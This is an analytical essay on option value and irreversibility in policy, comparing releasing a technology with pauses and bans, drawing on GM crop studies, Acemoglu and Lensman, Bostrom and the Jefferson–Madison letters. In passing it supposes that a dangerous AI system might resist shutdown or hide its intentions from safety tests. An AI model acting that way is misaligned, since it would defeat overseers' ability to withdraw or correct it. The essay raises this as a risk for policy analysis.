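Asking how hard it would be to bring a technology back is more useful than asking whether its withdrawal is irreversible. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes disarmament as a spectrum based on the cost and difficulty of rearming. At one end, a state dismantles its warheads but keeps the components and factories. At the other, it gives up all means of production, perhaps including civil nuclear power. A determined state might still be able to rearm from any point on the spectrum, so Ritchie distinguishes "adequate"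 from "total" irreversibility. The withdrawal of other technologies can also be adequate without being total. A government may not need to destroy every copy of a dangerous product if it can make the remaining ones rare or costly to use.

### What makes release better than waiting

Suppose that in the worked example the government can undo a harmful release at the start of period two, at a cost of *c*. If *c* is less than the loss of 150, it would do so after bad news. The value of releasing now is then

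10 + (0.7 × 100) − 0.3*c* = 80 − 0.3*c*

Waiting is worth 70, so release is better if the cost of withdrawal, *c*, is below about 33. That limit is the first-period gain of 10 divided by the 30 percent probability that the government will have to withdraw the technology. If withdrawal always works and costs less than the harm it prevents, the limit is the same whether that harm is 150 or 1,000.

The size of the harm matters a great deal if withdrawal can fail. If withdrawal is free but works only with probability *ρ*, releasing now is worth 80 − 45(1 − *ρ*). Release is better when *ρ* exceeds about 0.78, the same figure as for Rinehart's later law. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 150, *ρ* must exceed about 0.97.

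A release may also do harm before anyone detects the problem. Call this harm *h*, and assume that it occurs only if the technology is dangerous and that the government pays *c* whether or not the withdrawal works. Release is better than waiting when

*h* + *c* + 150(1 − *ρ*) < 10/0.3 ≈ 33

The three terms share one limit, so a high value for one leaves less room for the others. The table applies the rule to several cases.

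| Withdrawal after bad news | Harm before detection | Loss if withdrawal fails | Value of releasing now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 150 | 35 | Wait |
| Costs 20, always works | 0 | 150 | 74 | Release |
| Costs 50, always works | 0 | 150 | 65 | Wait |
| Free, works 90% of the time | 0 | 150 | 75.5 | Release |
| Free, works 90% of the time | 20 | 150 | 69.5 | Wait |
| Free, works 90% of the time | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | Wait |

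Slow withdrawal has the same effect as unreliable withdrawal. If harm builds up evenly over period two, release is worthwhile only if the government finishes withdrawing the technology within about 22 percent of that period. If the loss is 1,000, the limit falls to about 3 percent.

If a government can withdraw a technology after release, the quasi-option value stays at 45, but information is also useful after release. If withdrawal always works and costs 20, learning the truth is worth 39 to a government that has already released the technology. By Fisher and Hanemann's rule for yes-or-no decisions, the correction in favour of waiting is then 45 − 39 = 6, which is less than the first-period gain of 10.

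### Sectors that cannot switch back

Acemoglu and Lensman extend this reasoning to a technology that spreads through a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, after which the new technology does damage in every sector using it. With probability *η*, a sector that has adopted the new technology cannot switch back. Sectors that can switch back do so at once.

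Let *O* and *N* be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, which grow at rates *g* and *G*. The discount rate is *r*. After a disaster, yearly damage is *d* times *N*, with *d* at least 1. The current probability that a disaster will ever come is *µ*, and if one is coming, it arrives at a rate of *λ* a year. A planner who wants to maximise total output net of damage should let the sector adopt the new technology when

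*N* − *O* > *µλη* × [*O*/(*r* − *g*) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *G*)]

The left side is the sector's yearly gain from adopting the technology. On the right, *µλη* is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and leaves the sector stuck. The term in brackets is the loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's lost output plus the new technology's damage in excess of its output. If every sector could switch back, *η* would be zero and the planner would adopt the new technology wherever it was more productive, however likely a disaster was.

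The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the lower *µ* falls, so the planner gradually allows adoption in more dangerous sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20 percent probability of disaster and an expected arrival time of 20 years if one is coming. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the discount rate is 4 percent. The two technologies start out equally productive, and the old one improves by 2 percent a year. The table shows the dates the condition gives for these figures, with a row added for a smaller chance of being unable to switch back.

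| Growth of new technology | Chance of being stuck | First sectors adopt | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 50% | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 2.6% a year | 25% | Year 12 | Year 26 | Year 34 |
| 3.8% a year | 50% | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

In the first row, half of the sectors adopt the technology within 17 years of the first, and the rest follow in about 8 more. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) call this path slow and convex because adoption speeds up once a disaster has become unlikely. But in their online appendix, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time if sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology rather than in how much damage it could do.

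Faster growth brings the first adoption forward but delays the last by about 16 years. A technology that improves faster does more damage if it goes wrong, because damage in the model is proportional to capability. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less, since most of the benefits lie far in the future. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero. In the published version of their paper, Acemoglu and Lensman limit the result to large damages that are proportional to productivity. They confirm in the appendix that if damages stay fixed while the technology improves, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

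This makes it important for a government to investigate how harm varies with capability. Damage could plausibly be proportional to capability for disinformation or cyberattacks, since a more capable system can do more of both. That is less plausible for a harm such as students losing practice at writing, which a fairly simple model might cause in full.

In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The corrective tax is proportional to *η*, so, other things being equal, it should be highest where switching back is hardest. If the government can't set a different tax for each sector, it can still improve on leaving firms alone if it bars the most dangerous sectors from adopting the technology until a chosen date and lets the others decide when to adopt.

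The dates deserve little weight because Acemoglu and Lensman assumed the 50 percent chance of being stuck and acknowledge huge uncertainty about the other parameters. They also assume that a sector that can switch back does so immediately and without cost, which leaves out the harm done before withdrawal.

### Estimates for genetically modified crops

Agricultural economists have tried to put numbers on partial irreversibility. A farmer can stop planting a modified crop after any harvest, but can't retrieve genes that have spread to wild plants. European governments had blocked new approvals since the late 1990s under a de facto moratorium, which, unlike Switzerland's later one, had no set end date. Nobody had a good estimate of the permanent damage the crops might do. Demont, Wesseler and Tollens, in *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, therefore calculated how large that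 damage could be before release stopped being worthwhile:

Tolerable irreversible cost = irreversible benefits + reversible benefits/hurdle rate

Irreversible benefits include the lasting harm avoided by using less pesticide. The hurdle rate is how many euros of reversible benefit society should require for each euro of net irreversible cost. It is above 1 because of the value of waiting.

Demont and colleagues found hurdle rates for sugar beet that tolerates weedkiller ranging from 1.25 in France to 3.69 in Finland. On average across the European Union, the crop would bring reversible benefits of €199 per hectare a year and irreversible benefits of about €1.59. At the average hurdle rate of 1.67, Europe should accept the crop if its irreversible costs were below €121 per hectare a year, or about €103 million a year in total. That limit is 76 times the estimated irreversible benefits. Demont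 and colleagues doubted that the costs could be so much larger than the benefits, since the benefits come from reducing similar kinds of environmental harm.

They also found that the total benefits were only about €1 a year per household, so the crop should stay banned if households would pay that much to avoid the possible permanent damage. Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen (2007), in *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)*, ran into the same difficulty with two kinds of modified maize, one that tolerates weedkiller and another, Bt maize, that produces its own insecticide. The maximum tolerable irreversible cost of Bt maize was as high as €54 million a year in France, but less than €1 per person in every country. They estimated that Spain had gained about €135 million from five years of planting Bt maize, while France had given up about €310 million by not planting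 it. They still thought that postponing approvals until Europe had rules on labelling and on separating modified from ordinary crops could be considered wise.

Estimates of the benefits also varied widely. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty and the Adoption of Transgenic Crops*, Scatasta, Wesseler and Demont (2005) estimated that Bt maize grown for animal feed would cost French farming €18 million a year, and that Bt maize grown for human food would bring in only €1 million. Two years later, Wesseler and colleagues estimated that France would gain about €62 million a year from Bt maize with farm subsidies and €36 million without them. If the benefit were negative, release would be a bad choice whatever the hurdle rate.

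Another weakness is that the hurdle rates come from past swings in farmers' profits per hectare, so they measure the value of waiting to learn about farm incomes, not about gene flow or insects. The value of waiting to learn about these ecological questions could be much larger or smaller, depending on whether research during a ban would settle them. The calculations are therefore more useful for showing how much harm would justify a ban than how long it should last.

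Insects may evolve resistance to the toxin in Bt crops and lose it once farmers stop using the toxin. In *The Option Value of Scientific Uncertainty on Pest-Resistance Development of Transgenic Crops* (2001), Farrow, Morel, Wu and Casman modeled the net benefits of transgenic crops as fluctuating at random, with sudden jumps to represent changes in resistance. They treated gene drift as the irreversible cost.

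Demont and colleagues show that insect resistance can be biologically reversible but economically irreversible. In their hypothetical example, insects resist Bt maize for three years and then become permanently vulnerable again. The episode costs 1,600, which can't be recovered, on top of the lost benefits of those years. Adopting the crop immediately is worth 60, while waiting a year to see whether prices rise is worth 171.

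### When reversibility is itself uncertain

A government often won't know before release whether it could withdraw a technology. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, finds that even a small chance that an investment can't be changed later can affect the initial decision. People should invest less at first if they might be unable to reduce the investment later, and more if they might be unable to increase it. If they might be unable to do either, the best initial investment could be larger or smaller.

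When the choice is all-or-nothing, a risk-neutral government can use the average probability that withdrawal will work. Suppose this probability is equally likely to be 60 or 99 percent in the worked example. The average is 79.5 percent, just above the 78 percent needed, so release is worth about 70.8 and is slightly better than waiting. If the loss were 1,000, even a government that was 95 percent sure withdrawal would work perfectly should wait if it saw a remaining 5 percent chance that withdrawal was impossible.

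The average must cover only cases in which the technology turns out to be harmful, because only then will the government need to withdraw it. Suppose a recall would always succeed for a harmless technology but only 70 percent of the time for a harmful one, perhaps because it spreads faster or resists control. Recalls would then work 91 percent of the time overall, and the government might conclude from drills on harmless versions that they never fail. But release would be worth only 66.5, so the government should wait. This is a particular problem for AI, since a system dangerous enough to need shutting down might also be good at avoiding shutdown.

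Testing whether withdrawal works can still be valuable. If the government in the earlier case could find out before release whether withdrawal had a 60 or 99 percent chance of working, it would release the technology only if the chance was 99 percent. Its expected payoff would rise from 70.8 to about 74.8. Such a test doesn't have to reveal whether the technology is dangerous, so it may be possible even when the dangers are hard to study in advance.

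### Building the means of withdrawal

Before releasing a technology, a government can also make it easier to withdraw. A developer can keep an AI model on its own servers instead of publishing the weights, and geneticists have proposed gene drives that die out after a limited number of generations. Such measures let people benefit from the technology while they learn about it.

Acemoglu and Lensman's condition multiplies *µ* by *η*, so halving the chance that a sector will be stuck has the same effect as halving the probability of a disaster. With their starting figures, the probability of a disaster would fall from 20 to 10 percent after about 16 years without one. A measure that let half of the otherwise stuck sectors switch back would relax the condition by the same amount immediately. Full adoption would then come about nine years earlier, as the second row of the table of adoption dates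 shows.

A government should be willing to pay more for the ability to withdraw a technology when it would learn less by waiting. In the worked example, a tool that can withdraw the technology completely and is free to use raises the value of release from 35 to 80. If the government could learn the truth by waiting, its alternative is to wait, which is worth 70, so it should pay at most 10 for the tool. If it could learn the truth only through full-scale use, its alternative is to release the technology without the tool, which is worth 35, so it should pay up to 45.

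Funding should make withdrawal cheaper for society, not just for the person deciding. Demont and colleagues describe a farmer who must spend 1,600 on a machine for planting modified sugar beet. The crop will bring an extra 300 or 100 a year, with equal probability, and the farmer will learn which after a year. Investing now is worth 400 and waiting is worth 636, so the farmer waits. With a grant of 500 for planting the crop, investing now is worth 900 and waiting 864, so the farmer invests at once. A guarantee to refund at least 1,520 of the cost after a bad first year would have the same effect. Either offer shifts part of any loss to someone else. A machine that could plant both modified and conventional beet would reduce the total loss.

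Companies may also have reasons to make releases that are hard to undo. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models an AI firm that can choose between cheap, reversible patches and costly changes of direction. Debt can distort when the firm changes direction, but it doesn't affect when the firm releases a patch. This suggests that regulators should worry most about a developer's judgement when a release would be hard to reverse.

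Withdrawal can also become harder over time. As a technology spreads, more people copy it and more businesses depend on it, so a shutdown that would have been easy in the first month may be politically impossible in the fifth year. A government that released the technology because *ρ* was 0.9 would need to keep measuring *ρ* and stop further expansion before the chance of a successful withdrawal fell too low.

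## Whether a permanent ban keeps the option or destroys it

In the calculations so far, "waiting" has meant a restriction that the government can still lift. It is easy to lose sight of that condition and use the value of waiting to argue for a permanent ban:

1. Release closes off for good the option of a world without the technology.
2. A ban leaves both options open.
3. A government that is uncertain should keep its options open.
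4. So it should ban the technology permanently.

The possibility of partial withdrawal weakens the first premise, and the third can fail when harm builds up or when people learn only by using the technology. But even if both were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the second premise holds only for a ban that the government can lift, and the argument is for one that it might not be able to lift.

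### Three policies compared

The worked example shows how much this matters.

| Policy | If the technology is good (70%) | If it is bad (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 110 | −140 | 35 |
| Restrict, then lift after good news | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Irrevocable ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, release gives up the right to back out after bad news, which is worth 45, while an irrevocable ban gives up the right to go ahead after good news, which is worth 70. Anyone who opposes release because it destroys a valuable option therefore has a stronger reason to oppose the ban.

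The ranking of the policies depends on the odds. If the good outcome has only a 50 percent chance, release is worth −15, so an irrevocable ban is better. A restriction that the government can lift is worth 50, which is better still. In this model an irrevocable ban can never be worth more than a liftable one, because a government that can lift a ban can also leave it in place. The two are equal only when no news could make release worthwhile.

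Yudkowsky and Soares think people might eventually learn to build superintelligence safely, so option value alone can't explain why their draft treaty has unlimited duration. They would need a further reason, for example that governments might fail to renew a treaty with an end date.

Most real bans fall between the second and third rows of the table. Let *ℓ* be the chance that the government lifts the ban after learning that the technology is safe, and suppose it always keeps the ban after bad news. The ban is then worth 70*ℓ*, which exceeds the 35 from immediate release only if *ℓ* is above 50 percent. If the first-period gain from release were 30 instead of 10, *ℓ* would have to be above 79 percent. So a government that bans a technology because of the value of waiting needs some idea of how likely the ban is to be lifted if the technology proves safe.

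### How permanent are permanent bans?

An ordinary statute is the easiest kind of ban to end, even if its text contains the word "permanent".

Lawmakers can also deliberately make repeal harder, which lawyers call entrenchment. The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol from January 1920. Only another amendment could undo it, and 13 of the 48 states could block one. In 1930 Morris Sheppard, a senator who had helped to write the ban, said repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Repeal came in December 1933, less than ten months after Congress proposed it. Entrenchment did not prevent repeal once opinion had shifted far enough, though it might have stopped a less popular cause.

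Treaties can be harder to change because a single country may have a veto. The 1991 Madrid Protocol bans mining in Antarctica with no end date. Until 2048, changing the ban requires the agreement of every country with a vote under the Antarctic Treaty. After that, any of those countries can call a review conference, but an agreed change can't take effect unless all 26 countries that had a vote in 1991 ratify it. If the change has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave, so the majority could escape the ban without persuading every objector.

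A ban can also close off the option in practice even if it is easy to repeal on paper. Lost skills can have this effect, as they did with Fogbank, but usually only for a while. Stigma can last longer, partly because it discourages people from gathering the evidence that would remove it. In 1970 the United States put LSD and psilocybin in its most restrictive class of drugs, for substances with no accepted medical use. Scientists could still apply for permission to study them, but clinical research nearly stopped for about two decades, and without trials nobody could show that the drugs had a medical use.

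An agency that exists only to enforce a ban may have its own reasons to keep the ban going. Its staff will lose their jobs when the ban ends, and they will probably also be the government's main advisers on whether to end it. Even honest staff may give one-sided advice, because people who spend their careers looking for violations will know much more about the technology's dangers than about the benefits the public is missing.

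Some effects of a ban could outlast its repeal. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay, argues that stopping AI for more than a few decades would probably require something close to a global police state. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even a ban that raised the price by 1,000 percent might only delay cheap training by about a decade. Enforcers would then need ever wider powers, including control over research that people now publish freely. The essay compares the possible aftermath to East Germany, where voters still differ from those in the west decades after reunification.

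That forecast depends on costs continuing to fall during the ban, and the Yudkowsky–Soares treaty would restrict chips and algorithmic research partly to prevent this. Controls on nuclear material and chemical weapons have not required a police state, though neither technology has become cheaper nearly as quickly. If prices did keep falling, the ban might collapse instead of lasting for ever. In the worked example, a ban that collapsed in period two regardless of what people had learned would be worth only 25, less than releasing the technology at the start.

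### How a pause can harden

Governments might also end up with a permanent ban that nobody intended. Bostrom warns that a moratorium presented as brief could become permanent in practice, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent.

A government could repeatedly postpone lifting a ban, because people often discount imminent consequences much more steeply than distant ones. Bostrom gives the example of someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50 percent a minute to explain this. Suppose that lifting a ban does 10 units of harm in the year it happens, perhaps through accidents and public alarm, and brings 15 units of benefit afterwards. If officials give everything after the current year half its real weight, lifting the ban now looks like a net loss of 2.5, while lifting it next year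 looks like a net gain of 2.5. They therefore plan to lift it next year, but face the same calculation when that year arrives.

- Lifting the ban now: −10 + (½ × 15) = −2.5
- Lifting the ban next year: ½ × (−10 + 15) = 2.5

The officials sincerely plan to lift the ban next year. When next year comes, they face the same figures and postpone again.

Postponement could also continue without any such inconsistency. The people who influence the decision may always be neither very old nor very ill, and so benefit from waiting decades. After those decades, a new group with its own reasons to wait will have replaced them. But Bostrom's timing model suggests a limit to this delay. For people with 60 years left to live, the best wait in the model was about 15 years, by which time the risk would have fallen from 50 to about 23 percent. Successors with the same life expectancy would choose to launch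 at the same risk, so the launch would still come. Endless delay would require each new group to be more cautious than the last, perhaps because its members expected to live longer.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent indefinite procrastination, because a developer or country that kept waiting would see others go ahead. He worries more about a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. The danger of permanence therefore varies with the kind of pause:

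- **A leading developer uses up its lead.** The pause ends by itself when competitors catch up, so it has little chance of becoming permanent. It may also be very short, since the leading AI developers are at most months apart.
- **A government imposes a moratorium.** This can last longer than it should. Bostrom considers permanence less likely if officials act for technical reasons than if a political movement has stigmatised the whole idea of superintelligence.
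- **Governments agree on a worldwide prohibition.** If enforcement is tight, AI development can't continue anywhere, and no competitor's progress will force the question. Bostrom considers this the most likely of the three to become permanent.

Closing every loophole in a ban makes a dangerous release less likely, but it also removes the pressure that would otherwise end the ban.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives another reason why governments might hesitate to lift a ban, even if they have no bias towards delay. The longer a pause lasts, the bigger the sudden jump in capability that could follow it, which strengthens the case for extending it again. In Bostrom's basic model, by contrast, waiting steadily makes launch safer. A pause is much more likely to end if officials can see that the danger of ending it is falling each year.

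The essay also argues that developers might never be able to satisfy a rule requiring them to prove that an AI system is safe. A system could hide its intentions, and the author doubts that anyone could meet the standard within decades without a breakthrough in understanding how such systems work internally. A government could therefore create an indefinite ban just by setting a strict test. The essay compares this to American nuclear power, which has remained legal while its total capacity has hardly grown since 1990. Besides regulation, cheap gas and weak growth in demand also discouraged construction.

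Germany's nuclear moratorium is mixed evidence that temporary measures become permanent. The government announced a three-month pause after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and within months parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. But a 2002 law had already provided for a phase-out, and the moratorium suspended a recent decision to slow it down, so the pause probably revived an old policy more than it created a new one.

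The essay also counts the 1958 nuclear test moratorium as a pause that later became law, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. The 1963 treaty required new negotiations and still allowed underground tests. As counterexamples, the essay lists moratoriums that ended fairly quickly, including the 1974 one on recombinant DNA. A few cases chosen in this way can show that a pause may harden into a lasting ban, but a government can't use them to estimate how likely that is.

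The essay estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance of an AI ban that has no fixed end date and delays advanced AI by more than ten years. This personal estimate covers restrictions that society imposes by any route, including deliberate choice, so it isn't the chance that a six-month pause would turn into a ban.

Advocates of a long global ban may argue that it should last until there is broad agreement that the technology is safe or the risk is worth taking, however long that takes. On that view, a 50-year ban has become entrenched only if it continues after people have good reason to lift it.

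### Whose option is it?

Quasi-option value assumes the same decision-maker in both periods. That is reasonable for a government, but many of its citizens will die before the second period. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, half of the people now alive would be dead after about 28 years. A ban that ended then would have preserved the option for their country and their children, but not for the people who had died.

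A ban can be close to permanent for people now alive but temporary for humanity. Suppose a ban with no end date has a 1 percent chance of repeal each year. It would last 100 years on average, and the average person alive today would have only about a 29 percent chance of living to see it end. But the chance of it lasting 1,000 years is about 0.004 percent.

Releasing a technology, by contrast, lets people now alive enjoy its benefits, but if nobody can withdraw it, all later generations lose the choice of a world without it. Those generations have no vote in the decision, and they would never exist if the release caused extinction.

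Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for utilitarians who count possible future people equally, safety matters far more than speed. If humanity could eventually settle other galaxies, every year of delay would lose an enormous number of potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so any ordinary delay loses only a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million years is 1 percent of a billion.

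The conclusion rests on assumptions that *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* disputes. Bostrom's utilitarian counts twice as many settled galaxies as twice as good, treats existing people as replaceable, and gives future benefits the same weight as present ones. The argument also assumes that a delayed civilisation would be as valuable as one that began sooner. According to the essay, this last assumption is odd for people who worry that human values are fragile, because a million years of cultural change could alter those values as thoroughly as a badly designed AI could.

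The length of wait that can be justified depends heavily on the assumed discount rate. At 0.1 percent a year, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify waiting only 10 to 20 years, provided the chance of success was already at least one half. Bostrom's 2026 paper, which counts only people now alive, arrives at much shorter waits for a similar reason. His two papers differ mainly in whose losses they count, rather than in their assumptions about how AI would work.

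Although the 2003 argument suggests that delay loses little, it doesn't support a permanent ban. On this view, extinction is so bad because everything that could have come later is lost, and a ban that permanently kept humanity at its present level of technology would lose nearly as much. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) therefore counts "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never comes close to the technological capabilities it could have achieved, as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. The paper also argues from option value that, because people may be badly confused about what is ultimately worth having, they should preserve their ability to recognise it and steer towards it.

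The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar position in *The Precipice* (2020), which defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord called extinction the easiest example to grasp but said that other outcomes could also destroy that potential. *What is existential security*, a post made up mostly of quotations from the book, sets out the three phases that Ord recommends. Humanity would first reduce existential risk to a lasting low level, then undertake a "Long Reflection" on what kind of future to aim for, and only then try to achieve its potential. This plan could justify a very long pause on some technologies, but an irrevocable ban on a technology needed for the third phase would prevent humanity from completing it.

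Not every permanent ban would be a catastrophe of this sort. A world without human cloning could still become far richer and healthier. A world without superintelligence might also reach a high level of development by slower means, or it might not. People who care most about virtue, freedom or equality may see no tragedy in a lasting society with modest technology. How much a permanent ban destroys depends on what one thinks humanity's potential is.

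Those who do accept Bostrom's 2003 reasoning should weigh the chance that a pause becomes permanent alongside the chance of extinction. Suppose a pause would reduce the risk of extinction from 20 percent to 5 percent. If permanent stagnation is about as bad as extinction, the pause is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 16 percent. At that level, the chance of avoiding both outcomes is 0.95 × 0.84, or about 80 percent, the same as the chance of avoiding extinction without a pause. On this view, a pause that lasts 200 years and then ends would lose almost nothing, but a pause with a 20 percent chance of never ending would be a mistake even if it would probably end next year.

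Whether a ban eventually ends therefore depends on how the chance of repeal changes as the ban gets older. With a constant 1 percent yearly chance of repeal, a ban is certain to end eventually. If that chance starts at 1 percent but shrinks by 5 percent of its value each year, as skills disappear and habits become fixed, the ban has about an 82 percent chance of lasting forever.

Why a ban persists also affects the chance of ending it. According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopias, Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias into three types, depending on whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. A hardened ban could persist for similar reasons, even if life under it was far from dystopian. Everyone might want to end it but be unable to agree on terms, a powerful minority might enforce it, or most people might have come to approve of it. Widespread but mistaken approval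 could be the hardest to overcome, because hardly anyone would be trying to change the policy.

### May one generation bind the next?

The objection to perpetual laws is much older than these technologies. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson argued that no society can make a perpetual law because the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces but not use it up. He used the French naturalist Buffon's table of deaths to calculate that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every law should expire after that time.

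Jefferson anticipated the objection that a law that can be repealed leaves later generations as free as one that expires. He answered that this would be true only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. In practice, he argued, representation is unequal, factions take control of public bodies, and bribery and personal interest lead legislators astray. He concluded that a law of limited duration is "much more manageable than one which needs a ...". The same argument favors a time-limited pause on a dangerous technology over a standing ban, even when both are formally just as easy to end.

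James Madison, then a member of Congress, saw that the same obstacles could work in the other direction. In his reply of February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he warned that if laws expired on schedule, most property rights would disappear unless legislators renewed the laws in time. People who wanted to revive the old rules would fight with people who wanted new ones. The approaching deadline would lower the value of property, and the uncertainty would discourage steady work and favour the shrewd and enterprising.

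Madison's objection is especially serious when expiry permits something irreversible. A faction that could never win a vote to release a dangerous technology might release it by blocking the renewal of a pause. A legislature can repeal a ban that has lasted a year too long, but it may be unable to restore a pause that lapsed a year too early. Companies would also have reason to prepare for the deadline by stockpiling equipment, which would make the release more abrupt.

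Madison also denied that each generation starts free of inherited obligations. A country might borrow money to repel an invasion whose evils would otherwise "descend through many generations", and he thought it fair for those generations to help repay the debt, provided their burden did not exceed the benefit they had received. A ban that saved later generations from a catastrophe could pass this test while the danger lasted. Once the technology was safe, the ban would burden them without any benefit. Madison thought people could tacitly assent to old laws by not opposing them, but a lack of opposition is weak evidence of consent when repeal is very difficult.

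Jefferson's principle applies at least as strongly against release as against a ban. Someone with a usufruct may harvest the crop but may not ruin the field, and an irreversible release that goes wrong ruins it for everyone who comes later. Successors can repeal even a law that is very hard to repeal if enough of them want to, but they cannot remove a self-spreading organism by majority vote. For a consistent Jeffersonian, the objectionable policies are irreversible release and an irrevocable ban, because each settles the matter for people who had no part in it.

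### Will successors use the option well?

An option has little value if the people who inherit it will misuse it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* raises this objection in a different debate, against the argument that humanity should avoid extinction partly so that wiser descendants can decide its future. It argues that in the worst futures, people will probably lack the power or the motivation to change course, since a future in which they had both would be unlikely to be so bad.

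Two of the works it quotes make this point more precisely. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would decide worse than people could today. Lukas Gloor argues that deferring a decision to successors helps mainly in futures where thoughtful people are in charge, which need help least. Gloor still considers option value relevant and thinks it can matter a great deal when uncertainty about values is substantial.

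The same worry applies to lifting a ban. The 70 in the worked example assumes that the later government follows the evidence. If it would release the technology whatever it learned, the ban is worth 25. If the possible loss were also 1,000 instead of 150, leaving the decision to that government would be worth −230, and an irrevocable ban, at 0, would be better. Distrust of later governments is therefore a coherent reason for wanting a ban that nobody can lift. The information they gain has no value in this case, because they would ignore it.

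A government that wants to bind its successors for this reason must be confident that their judgement will be worse than its own, even though they will know more. It must also be able to bind them, and leaders reckless enough to release a technology despite strong evidence against doing so might be as willing to break a treaty or ignore a constitutional amendment. Entrenchment works best on governments that respect the law, which may also be the most likely to use the option responsibly. It could still help against a brief lapse of judgement, since requiring a large majority or a year's notice gives opponents time to respond.

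Distrust of future decision-makers also weakens the case for releasing a technology now and withdrawing it later. The people who decide after a ban will probably be much like those who decide today, unless enforcing the ban has greatly changed their institutions. But if a superintelligence were released and turned out badly, people might no longer be making the decision.

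## Two kinds of error when a restriction is reviewed

If a government were certain to judge correctly at every review, it would gain nothing by making a restriction hard to lift, since it could always leave the restriction in place. The case for a permanent ban over a time-limited pause therefore depends on the chance that later reviewers will decide wrongly.

There is an exception if people change their behaviour because they expect a review. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model a regulator that learns about an activity's harm only after a private party has undertaken it, when undoing it is costly. They work out when the regulator should commit not to review the activity again. A government might similarly want to commit to a ban, for example to stop companies from stockpiling equipment in the hope that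 the ban will be lifted early.

Reviewers can make two kinds of mistake. Wrongful lifting means ending a restriction on a technology that is too dangerous. Wrongful retention means keeping a restriction on a technology that is safe enough to be worth having. A later review can correct wrongful retention, but it cannot correct wrongful lifting if nobody can withdraw the technology.

### What happens when nobody acts

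A pause ends if nobody acts, while a standing ban continues. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that this difference matters a great deal because it is hard to get anything through a legislature. Blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a new law. In the United States, a bill needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Supporters of a pause must pass such a bill to extend it, whereas opponents of a standing ban must pass one to repeal it.

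Members of the first Congress argued about this in 1789, when they debated whether the Impost Act, a tariff law, should have an end date. Some thought it unnecessary, because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block a repeal. Madison proposed the end date and won, though the following year he criticised Jefferson's plan for all laws to expire.

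With a pause, the same obstacles favour lifting the restriction. Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years in 1994, and the ban lapsed in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent. Its opponents never had to win a vote to end it. A rule that lapses unless renewed therefore has a higher risk of wrongful lifting, and a lower risk of wrongful retention, than a rule that stays unless repealed.

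According to *After the sunset*, a temporary law can continue to affect behaviour after it expires, including compliance that never depended on enforcement. Some developers might keep the safety practices they adopted during a pause after it lapsed, but that would help little if a single developer could release the technology for everyone.

### Comparing the two errors

The following comparison is an illustration, and its error rates are invented. Let *p* be the probability that the technology is safe, *G* the gain from releasing it if it is safe, and *L* the loss from releasing it if it is dangerous. Let *r* be the chance that the restriction ends at the review if the technology is safe, and *e* the chance that it ends if the technology is dangerous. The restriction is then worth

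*r* × *p* × *G* − *e* × (1 − *p*) × *L*

Write *rP* and *eP* for a pause and *rB* and *eB* for a standing ban. The pause is better if

(*rP* − *rB*) × *p* × *G* > (*eP* − *eB*) × (1 − *p*) × *L*

The left side is what people gain because a pause is more likely to let a safe technology through. The right side is what they lose because it is also more likely to let a dangerous one through.

As in the worked example, this calculation uses a 70 percent chance that the technology is safe and a gain of 100 if it is. It assumes that a pause ends 90 percent of the time if the technology is safe and 20 percent of the time if it is dangerous, compared with 50 and 5 percent for a standing ban. Relative to the ban, the pause adds an expected gain of 0.4 × 0.7 × 100 = 28 and an expected loss of 0.15 × 0.3 × *L* = 0.045*L*, where *L* is the loss if the restriction ends and the technology is dangerous.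 The pause is better if *L* is below about 620.

| Loss from a dangerous release | Release now | Pause | Standing ban | Irrevocable ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 35 | 54 | 33 | 0 |
| 500 | −70 | 33 | 27.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −220 | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| 3,000 | −820 | −117 | −10 | 0 |

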